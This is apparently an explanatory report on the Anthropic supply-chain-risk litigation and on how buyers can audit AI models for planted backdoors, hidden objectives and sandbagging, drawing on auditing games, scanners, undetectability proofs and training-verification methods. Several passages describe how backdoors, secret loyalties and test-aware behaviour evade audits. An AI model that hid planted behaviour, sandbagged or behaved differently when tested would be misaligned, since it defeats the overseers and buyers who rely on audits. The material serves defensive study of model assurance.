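Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, gave the Department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that if Anthropic thought someone had crossed its red lines during a military operation, the company could switch Claude off or change its behavior. He said the Department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors or concealed biases. The government also argued that a model is too large and opaque for the Department to inspect as it would hardware.

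Michael had some reason to think Anthropic might want a say in operations. He stated that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an attack. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another contractor, had questioned Claude's use in one operation. But Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

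Anthropic replied that it has no kill switch. Two of its executives testified in writing that once a model is on the Department's systems, the company can't reach it, change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic also couldn't patch a model like ordinary software. It would have to train a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud providers would test before anyone used it. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the government produced no evidence to contradict it.

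The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael was still warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers had told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a new version before delivering it, so that the model followed the company's moral judgements without the Department's knowledge. Unlike a kill switch, which would have been a power over a working system, such an alteration would be hidden functionality, much like the backdoor in the bank's loan model.

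### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

The law before Lin, section 3252 of the military procurement code, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", and Anthropic had told the Department exactly what it wouldn't agree to.

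Lin accepted that a poisoned update was a hypothetical risk. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates. Only the Department's distrust set Anthropic apart, and that rested mainly on the company's questions, its bargaining position and its criticism of the government. She found no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage, meaning no specific, stated reason that a court could examine. The government didn't claim that its own audit of Anthropic's technology had found anything.

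The government's conduct also made Lin doubt that it believed its own warning. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive areas. Lin concluded that the designation was a pretext for punishing a critic, which violated the First Amendment. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, since it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. She found, too, that the Department had skipped safeguards in the law and its own rules. It never explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the risk assessment came from Michael when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

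Lin's reasoning about tests depends heavily on the government's failure to rebut Anthropic's evidence that the Department's testing would catch a planted weakness. The government could have cited research such as the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable. Lin had to decide on the evidence in front of her, so her ruling doesn't establish that testing can clear a model.

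Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's decision gives too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else, which Lin left it free to do, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything.

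### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. At a hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's side to forget about the kill switch, because the Department would still worry that "the model is unpredictable" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

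On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic, in an opinion by Katsas. The law in this case was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply chain risk also begins with sabotage and malicious functions, but ends with the words "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court. Its critical analysis, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), describes the majority's answer.

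The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Read this way, neither word requires a bad motive or secrecy, so the designation could rest on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The judges also thought courts owe the Department more deference when a decision involves assessing national security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion.

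Anthropic's point that it can't alter a deployed model didn't persuade them, because the Department will always need new versions. The bank would be in a similar position if it needed a new loan model each year to keep up with changes in the economy. The contractor couldn't alter the model already in use, but it could plant something in each replacement.

Lin had considered the same risk but had found no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, because the Department decides when to install a new version. Her argument is strong if the Department can keep using an old model for a while, but weaker if enemies are improving their own systems and the old model soon becomes a handicap.

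### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. Using the same rules of interpretation and the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A supplier that openly negotiates limits on its product is neither subversive nor deceptive.

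The wording can support either side. "Maliciously" applies only to introducing an unwanted function, so Congress may have left malice out of "manipulate" on purpose. But readers usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, which here include sabotage.

Henderson also objected that if motive is irrelevant, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" the product. The Department then no longer has to show a risk of anything worse. If the bank's contractor offered a model that refused all loans at very high interest rates, and said so in the contract, the bank could use a rule like the majority's to put that contractor in the same category as one that had secretly sold approvals.

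### Different laws, different results

The two courts applied different laws to separate designations, so their rulings don't flatly contradict each other. Anthropic (2026) made the same distinction in its brief to the D.C. Circuit.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first enacted in the defence authorisation act for 2011 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 act |
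| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | Anthropic doesn't meet the definition | The Department could treat Anthropic as a risk |

A supplier could be a risk under the 2018 act without being an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth hadn't exceeded any constitutional limit. But Lin was also judging the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online, which went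 much further than either designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against an earlier, temporary order by Lin, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

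### Capacity and intent

The majority's approach has the practical advantage that the Department can exclude a supplier without proving it planned sabotage. Evidence of intent is usually in the supplier's own files, and Volkswagen's regulators didn't get it until the company confessed. If the Department needed that proof, it would often have to wait until the sabotage had happened, and suing for damages can't reverse a military defeat.

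But every company that trains a model could hide something in the next version, including the rivals the Department would use in Anthropic's place. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a risk, officials can choose whom to exclude on other grounds, and Lin found that they had chosen Anthropic because of its criticism. Katsas and Rao might reply that the Department is entitled to accept a risk from a supplier it trusts and refuse the same risk from one it doesn't. Whether that reply works depends on what conduct can justify the Department's distrust.

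Anthropic's open refusal is ambiguous evidence about whether it would commit sabotage. A company that planned to poison Claude would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing. But a company that would rather lose a large contract than allow a certain use has a stronger motive to prevent that use than a company that doesn't care. The government gave Lin no evidence of which consideration was stronger.

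A disclosed restriction can also have the same effect in the field as a hidden one, because in either case the system may refuse a soldier's order. But the Department could have planned for a disclosed restriction by negotiating, buying another model or not using Claude for that task. The 2018 act, as the majority reads it, gives the Department the same power over both kinds of restriction.

### Who pays for the doubt

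The two courts differed on how much harm a supplier should bear when nobody can show whether it is dangerous. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war (MeriTalk quotes the order). That reasoning leaves the supplier to bear the loss if the designation is a mistake. Lin gave more weight to Anthropic's losses. The company estimated that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries. She also thought other companies would hesitate to criticise the government if they could face the same treatment.

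Part of that harm came from Hegseth's announcement, which seemed to forbid military contractors from using Claude for anything. The government took a much narrower position in court. *ICYMI: Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, records the government's assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department. Lin noted that the government no longer defended the wider ban.

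Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that a Department that didn't trust Claude could simply stop buying it. Swingle answered that the Department had needed to act quickly. How much the label adds to an ordinary refusal to buy matters a great deal, as some invented figures show. Suppose a poisoned model would cost the Department $100 billion, and the label costs the supplier $2 billion more than losing the Department's own business would. The label is then worth its cost in these cases:

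| Share of the loss that not buying would prevent | Loss that only the label would prevent | Probability of sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | Above 2% |
| Half | $50 billion | Above 4% |
| 95% | $5 billion | Above 40% |

The middle row is the government's best argument for the label, that Claude could still reach military systems through subcontractors even if the Department stopped buying it directly. When the government made this argument to Lin, she answered that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned subcontractors and that the Department hadn't explained why the ordinary rules for excluding them would fail.

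## What testing and inspecting a finished model can show

Judge Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that the Department's tests would catch a planted weakness, because the government offered nothing against it. Since 2025, researchers have been checking how well such tests work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The results depend a good deal on what the auditors are allowed to examine.

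### What an auditor can examine

An auditor with black-box access to the bank's loan model can submit applications and read the decisions. She can measure the model's accuracy, change one field at a time to see which ones affect the decision, and compare refusals across districts. But she can't test every possible application. Fifty thousand loan amounts, 80 ages and 200,000 incomes make 800 billion combinations, even before names and addresses are included. Testing those combinations at a thousand a second would take about 25 years.

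With white-box access, she can see the model's weights and its activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model handles a particular application. She can compare them with those of a model she trusts, or train a copy of the model further and see what changes.

If she also has the training data, she may hardly need the model, because she can check the bribed engineer's false defaults against the bank's own repayment records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data, source code, logs and internal documents.

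Writers use "grey-box" for two kinds of access between white-box and black-box. Some mean seeing part of a model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for having the logs and instructions that surround a model but not its weights. According to that paper, after something goes wrong, the developer typically has white-box access, the company that deployed the model has grey-box access, and a regulator called in afterwards can only send queries. This gives the most access to the developer, which also has the most to hide. If the contractor handed over the model itself, the bank is slightly better placed than most deployers because it has the weights, though not the training data.

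*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models are often restricted to queries, with limited technical information and days rather than weeks to work in. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have mostly solved these problems with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Their paper is about tests for dangerous abilities, but the bank could offer the same arrangements to a contractor that cites secrecy in refusing to show its training data.

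### Blind auditing games

The best-known experiment on finding planted behaviour is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. These biases lead reward models to give high marks to things people don't actually want. One symptom, reported in a later investigation of the same model, was that it recommended bottled water too often.

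*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and that three of them found it. Simply asking the model about its objective didn't work under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into interpretable features, could recover the objective. When Anthropic later gave AI auditors the same task, interpretability tools like these and a search of the training data by meaning were key to their success.

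Three out of four is an encouraging result, but the game included no innocent models, so it couldn't show how often auditors would accuse one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that did include some, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A red team prepared five models. Two concealed abilities by doing worse on certain tests than they could have, which researchers call sandbagging. The other three were innocent but had odd habits, such as switching languages.

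The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours querying the models and examining their activations, and classified one of the five correctly. They identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. The institute then gave them up to 80 more hours and let them train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

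The most useful technique was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That doesn't matter to a company that only wants a working model. But the technique worked only when the researchers trained the model on the same kind of task it was failing on purpose, so the bank would have to know roughly which tasks were affected.

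Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer statistical guarantees because they had only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors. Their red team was trying hard to win, so the game is a fair imitation of a malicious developer but a pessimistic guide to how well auditors would find faults that arise by accident.

### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI auditor as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found the hidden objective in Marks's model in 13 per cent of attempts. The agent tended to get stuck on its early ideas, and the rate rose to 42 per cent when researchers pooled the findings of many copies. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so these figures may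 overstate its ability. A second agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, but it did so by producing many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, from flattering the user to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

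| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a white-box tool that adjusts activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and an assistant that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and an assistant that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and an assistant that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

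The three best tools only queried the model. White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others, which is surprising given the success of interpretability in the earlier game. This was partly because the investigator used its tools badly. On a model that cheated at programming problems, one tool found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a newer model might do better with the same tools.

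Success rates varied widely between groups of models. On the group that was hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Someone who really wanted to hide something in a model would try to make it as hard to audit as these. All 56 models also had something hidden in them. A bank that received ten guesses about a model with nothing hidden in it would have to investigate ten false leads.

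Another approach is to make the model describe itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single add-on that could be attached to any copy to make it describe what it had learned. With this add-on, the investigator succeeded in 59 per cent of runs on the same benchmark, one point above the best tool in the table. On a replica of Marks's model, the add-on brought out 16 of 52 planted habits but never the objective behind them, so an auditor would still have had to work out what the habits were for.

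The add-on also gave some evidence about the two sandbaggers from the British game. It described sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for models that misbehaved in other ways. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, so one such answer would raise the estimated probability that a model is sandbagging from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

In November 2026, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé at Google DeepMind improved on the method in *WaXup*. They raised the share of self-descriptions that named the planted behaviour from roughly 15 to 20 per cent, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. In the group of models where their method helped least, the gain was about a third of a point. An add-on of this kind works only on versions of the model it was made for. It also does less well if the behaviour was already in that model before anyone adapted it. When Shenoy and colleagues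 tested this with two behaviours, the share of correct descriptions fell from 22 to 8 per cent for one and from 26 to 10 per cent for the other. The bank would face this problem if the contractor started from a downloaded model that already had a backdoor.

All these methods need a model that can hold a conversation, so they might help with the contractor's negotiating assistant but not with a loan classifier, which can't answer questions about itself.

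Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only query a model never detected its planted loyalty to a politician unless they already knew who the politician was, and seldom did even then. An auditor could test a list of possible beneficiaries one by one, but the number of conversations grows quickly. Testing 50 beneficiaries under 200 conditions in which the loyalty might appear, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also need to run the same tests on an ordinary model, because ordinary models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal when the prompts were extreme enough.

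### Scanners for weights and training data

Scanners look for signs of a planted backdoor without conversing with the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The backdoors in that test always produced a fixed output, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

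The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, since a scanner with that rate would give the same result one time in twenty. If the rate were that high and 1 per cent of models had something planted in them, only about 4 per cent of the models the scanner flagged would actually contain anything planted.

A scanner can flag clean models just because they were trained differently. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector that had looked reliable flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained in smaller steps than the models used to calibrate the detector. An adjustment removed these false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. A bank can't be sure that its contractor's training methods resemble those used for the models a scanner was tested on.

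White-box access, which lets testers examine a model's internals, can reveal behaviour that is easy to miss in its outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a backdoored model wrote 512 passages at random, only one of which related to the planted behaviour. A person reading them would probably have missed that passage, but it stood out when researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of another model.

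Lamerton and Roger got much better results from examining the training data than from querying the model. They took 100 random conversations from each training set and had an AI model rate how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven with the top rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the top rating was poisoned, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

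A sample of 100 is enough only when the poison is fairly common. If one record in 10,000 is poisoned, the sample has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, so the auditor has to screen the whole set and accept more false alarms. Lamerton and Roger also warn that some poisoned data may look harmless to any monitor.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the bank runs 30 tests and finds nothing wrong. If the model misbehaves on a share q of inputs, the chance that it passes 30 independent tests is (1 − q)³⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when q is about 9.5 per cent, so the bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves on no more than about 9.5 per cent of inputs. To lower that limit to one in a million, the bank would need about three million clean tests.

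Even then, the limit applies only to inputs like those tested. Lamerton and Roger ran their queries in batches of 30, and batch after batch found no sign of the loyalty in models that showed it in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring it out. The audits had drawn their questions from a different population of inputs than the one that brought out the loyalty, so they missed it even though the arithmetic was correct.

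Audits also tend to be easy to tell from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to distinguish an automated auditor's conversations from real ones. The score rose from 4.6 per cent to 32.8 per cent when they gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code to work with. The models they tested cheated about as often either way, so the lack of realism may not have mattered there. It would matter for a model built to behave well whenever it detected a test, as Volkswagen's cars were.

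How much a clean audit should reassure the bank depends on how often audits catch plants and how suspicious the bank was initially. Let p be the probability of a plant before the audit and d the share of plants that the audit catches. If the audit never fails a clean model, the probability of a plant after a clean result is p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). If 100 of 10,000 models carry a plant, an audit that catches 10 per cent of plants finds 10 and passes 9,990 models, 90 of which carry a plant. The probability of a plant after a clean result is therefore 0.90 per cent, only slightly below the 1 per cent before the audit.

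| Share of plants the audit catches | Chance of a plant after a clean audit, if it was 1% before | If it was 33% before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.90% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 4.7% |

The last column uses the lower of the two probabilities from the earlier worked example, where the bank had noticed a strange pattern of refusals. In that example, suspending the model for a month was worthwhile if the chance of a plant was above 1 per cent. If an audit that catches nine plants in ten found nothing, the chance would still be well above that threshold. The bank would need an audit that catches about 98 per cent of plants to put the model back into use based on the audit alone.

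Nobody knows which row applies to a real contractor. The 58 per cent from the benchmark may not apply, because it is the rate for particular behaviours that researchers planted in particular language models, and the investigator had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. The rate could be far lower against a planter who had studied the auditor's methods, or higher for a clumsy plant in a small model, especially if the auditor has the training data. An auditor who reports a clean result should say what kinds of plant she looked for and how many of them her methods catch in trials, because the bank can learn very little from the result without those figures.

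### Backdoors that pass every inspection

The top row of the table applies to some backdoors, however good the auditor is. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that certain models can contain a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect, even with access to the weights and the training data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended this result to a class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026).

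Both proofs rest on assumptions. An "efficient" inspection is one whose running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model, which rules out trying every possibility. The 2022 result covers any classifier if auditors can only query the model, and assumes only that digital signatures, which people already use to authenticate software, are secure. If auditors have the weights, the result covers two simple training methods, both for networks with a single hidden layer. This part also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Some of these problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on related problems. If someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems, this part of the proof would fail, and the encryption could be at risk too.

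The 2026 result requires three things of the network:

1. Its first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses the input into fewer numbers.
2. Its later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
3. Its inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Loan applications easily satisfy the third condition. Whether the bank's model satisfies the other two depends on how the contractor designed it, and a contractor that wanted to hide something could choose a design that satisfies both.

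In these networks, a backdoored model and an honest one are so alike statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly do better than guess which is which. This result needs no unproven assumption, but Bogdanov and colleagues do need one for their claim that nobody without the secret can find the inputs that exploit the backdoor. These inputs are pairs that differ greatly but get almost the same output, whereas in the 2022 paper a tiny change to an input flips the answer. An honestly trained network of this class also has such pairs, but the dishonest trainer knows how to find them, and no examination of the network could show what he knows.

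Neither proof establishes much about the large language models behind chatbots when the auditor has the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues mention work from 2024 that extends to language models, but its methods are far too inefficient for practical use. Pessimism about chatbots therefore rests on experiments. Better tools could change the experimental results, but they can't overturn the proofs as long as the proofs' assumptions hold.

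The bank might be able to disable a backdoor it can't detect, for example by rounding every loan amount to the nearest thousand before the model receives it, so that 20,013 becomes 20,000. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar defence, which adds random noise to each input, and found that it works if the bank knows how large the planter's alterations are. But a planter who expects the noise can make larger alterations, and adding enough noise to mask those could make the model useless for ordinary customers. The researchers also showed that some backdoors survive further training.

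### Planters who make mistakes

One can reply that all this assumes an expert who hides something in a model without making mistakes, and that real wrongdoers are seldom like that, as Volkswagen's emails and Grok's remarks about South Africa show. The bribed engineer in the bank's case only changed some records and used no cryptography.

Audits are worth having even if they can't catch every backdoor, because most people who might plant something in a loan model probably couldn't build an undetectable one. An audit can stop these people, and it also deters them because they can't be sure which checks the auditor will run.

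Mistakes help only if someone can notice them. One of Lamerton and Roger's models, cruder than the others, sided with the wrong politician in up to 19 of 100 conversations, while the careful models did so at most once. Query-only audits missed the crude model too when the auditor didn't know whom it served. The known cases also leave out anything planted that nobody has found.

Using a backdoor creates records however well it was built, so records are a better reason for hope than the planter's clumsiness. The "profile-cleaning" service needs customers. Suppose 200 people buy a loan approval in a year and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving the secret away. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 87 per cent. Each altered application also stays in the bank's files. But by then the bank has made 200 bad loans, and a planter who uses the backdoor only once, for a very large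 loan, runs hardly any of this risk.

The reply is therefore a reason to audit more than the finished model. An auditor who receives only the model will never see emails, payments or logs of who changed the data, because these are not in the weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep logs that nobody can alter afterwards and auditable records of where their training data came from, though they consider both practices badly underdeveloped. The bank would also need some assurance that the records the contractor shows it are for the model the bank bought.

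## Verifying how a model was made and which model is running

A contractor could show the bank a clean set of training files that were not used to train the model it delivered. Even if the files are the right ones, the training software may have added something to the model. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed how someone could use a compiler to plant a backdoor in a program without leaving any sign of it in the source code.

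### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson's attack on Unix had three steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the login program, it added a second password that he knew. He could then log in as any user, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon notice.
2. He added another change, so that whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler.
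3. He translated this source code once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean, but every compiler built with the old one would still contain the attack. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attack at a lower level, such as the instructions built into a processor, would be even harder to detect.

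In machine learning, the training data and training program correspond to the source code, the weights to the machine code, and the software libraries and chips that run the training to the compiler. Even if the bank's experts read every loan record and every line of the contractor's program and found nothing wrong, a corrupted library could still have added a backdoor during training. A downloaded starting model that already has a backdoor poses the same danger as Thompson's installed compiler.

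### Records of the data and the training

The simplest remedy is a record of where the data came from. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the bank signs a hash of its loan records with a secret key before sending them, an auditor can later check whether a training file that the contractor presents is the one the bank sent.

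This would expose the bribed engineer's false defaults if the bank supplied the records and the contractor presented the altered file. It wouldn't help if an outsider had poisoned a dataset before the supplier signed it. A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it. The bank still has to trust that the contents were true, that nobody had stolen the key, and that the contractor trained the model on that file.

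A log of the contractor's work can use hashes too. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 40, entry 41 no longer matches. A contractor that controls the whole log could recompute every later entry, so it should send the latest hash to the bank each day. The bank can then detect any change to older entries, but not an event that nobody logged.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces that risk by having a program log the training. At every step, the program records a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. It also reruns a random 1 per cent of steps to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. If someone tampers with 500 steps, the chance that none of them is rerun is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance is 37 per cent for 100 steps and 99 per cent for one.

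Liu and Sharma detected nearly all the poisoning attacks they tried, but they had spread those attacks evenly through the training. A planter who put all the poison into one or two steps would be much more likely to escape detection. Their method also assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify the logging program, which runs on the trainer's own computers. They disguise the program's code to make this difficult, but the bank has to trust that the disguise works.

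### Training the model again

The bank could check the contractor's account more directly by repeating the training with the same data, program and random numbers. If it gets the same weights, the contractor's files are enough to explain the model. But even when the account is true, a rerun often gives slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the rounded result. A computer that keeps three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

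A cheater could blame these differences for a mismatch. The company Gensyn removed them by fixing the order of every operation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, which Gensyn released in September 2026 along with its training data and a tool that lets anyone rerun any single training step on ordinary hardware. The result must match the published one exactly. The whole run took 48 processors about a month, which is too much for one auditor to repeat, so the researchers hope many volunteers will each check a few steps.

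*ReplayAudit* (2026) studies another way to save work, in which an auditor uses sealed records of how much the model changed during each part of training to help decide which parts to rerun.

An exact match proves that the published data and program produced the model. The comparison would expose a contractor that had secretly added data. However, the auditor's rerun depends on the library that performs these exact calculations, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If that library contained an attack like Thompson's, the rerun would reproduce the attack and the results would still match. An auditor could reduce this risk by using a second library that other people wrote, provided it rounded every number in the same way.

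The bank's best check is probably to repeat the whole training, since its loan classifier is small enough to allow this. If the contractor won't hand over the data, the bank at least knows that it can't confirm how the model was made.

### Giving several providers the same job

A buyer can also compare trainers with one another. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, tested this idea in April 2025. Their method works as follows:

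1. A client sends its data, training program and starting weights to one cloud provider, which returns the model after each stretch of training.
2. For some stretches, the client sends the same job to several other providers.
3. The client measures how differently the returned models behave. Honest providers' models differ only by chance, so they form a tight cluster. A provider that also taught its model a backdoor tends to return one outside the cluster.

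The researchers simulated 16 providers on separate machines. Eight were honest, and each of the other eight planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs with various settings, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6 per cent. According to the detailed results, it caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly accused one honest provider, although the paper's summary gives 99.6 per cent as the share of malicious providers identified.

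Most of these tests used small image classifiers. The researchers also classified all five providers correctly in a test with news articles, but their preferred way of comparing models doesn't work for systems that generate text. The method could suit a loan classifier, though nobody tested it on one.

The result also depends on the malicious providers acting separately. If they all plant the same backdoor, their models form a cluster, and the method may make many mistakes unless honest providers outnumber them. Even without collusion, the standard version needed about six honest providers to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, and clients with only one provider cannot use the method because they have no other models to compare.

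Checking every stretch of training would take a lot of computing. One of the training runs had 45 stretches. Repeating nine of them with 15 extra providers would add 135 stretches, three times the work of the original run. If someone had planted a backdoor in a single stretch, those checks would have only a 20 per cent chance of covering it. Jia and colleagues point out that later training may erase such a backdoor if nothing reinforces it, so someone who tampers only once risks losing the backdoor.

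The client in this experiment already has the data and the program and needs only computing power. The method would therefore protect the contractor from a dishonest cloud company more easily than it would protect the bank from the contractor.

### Proofs of training and what they cost

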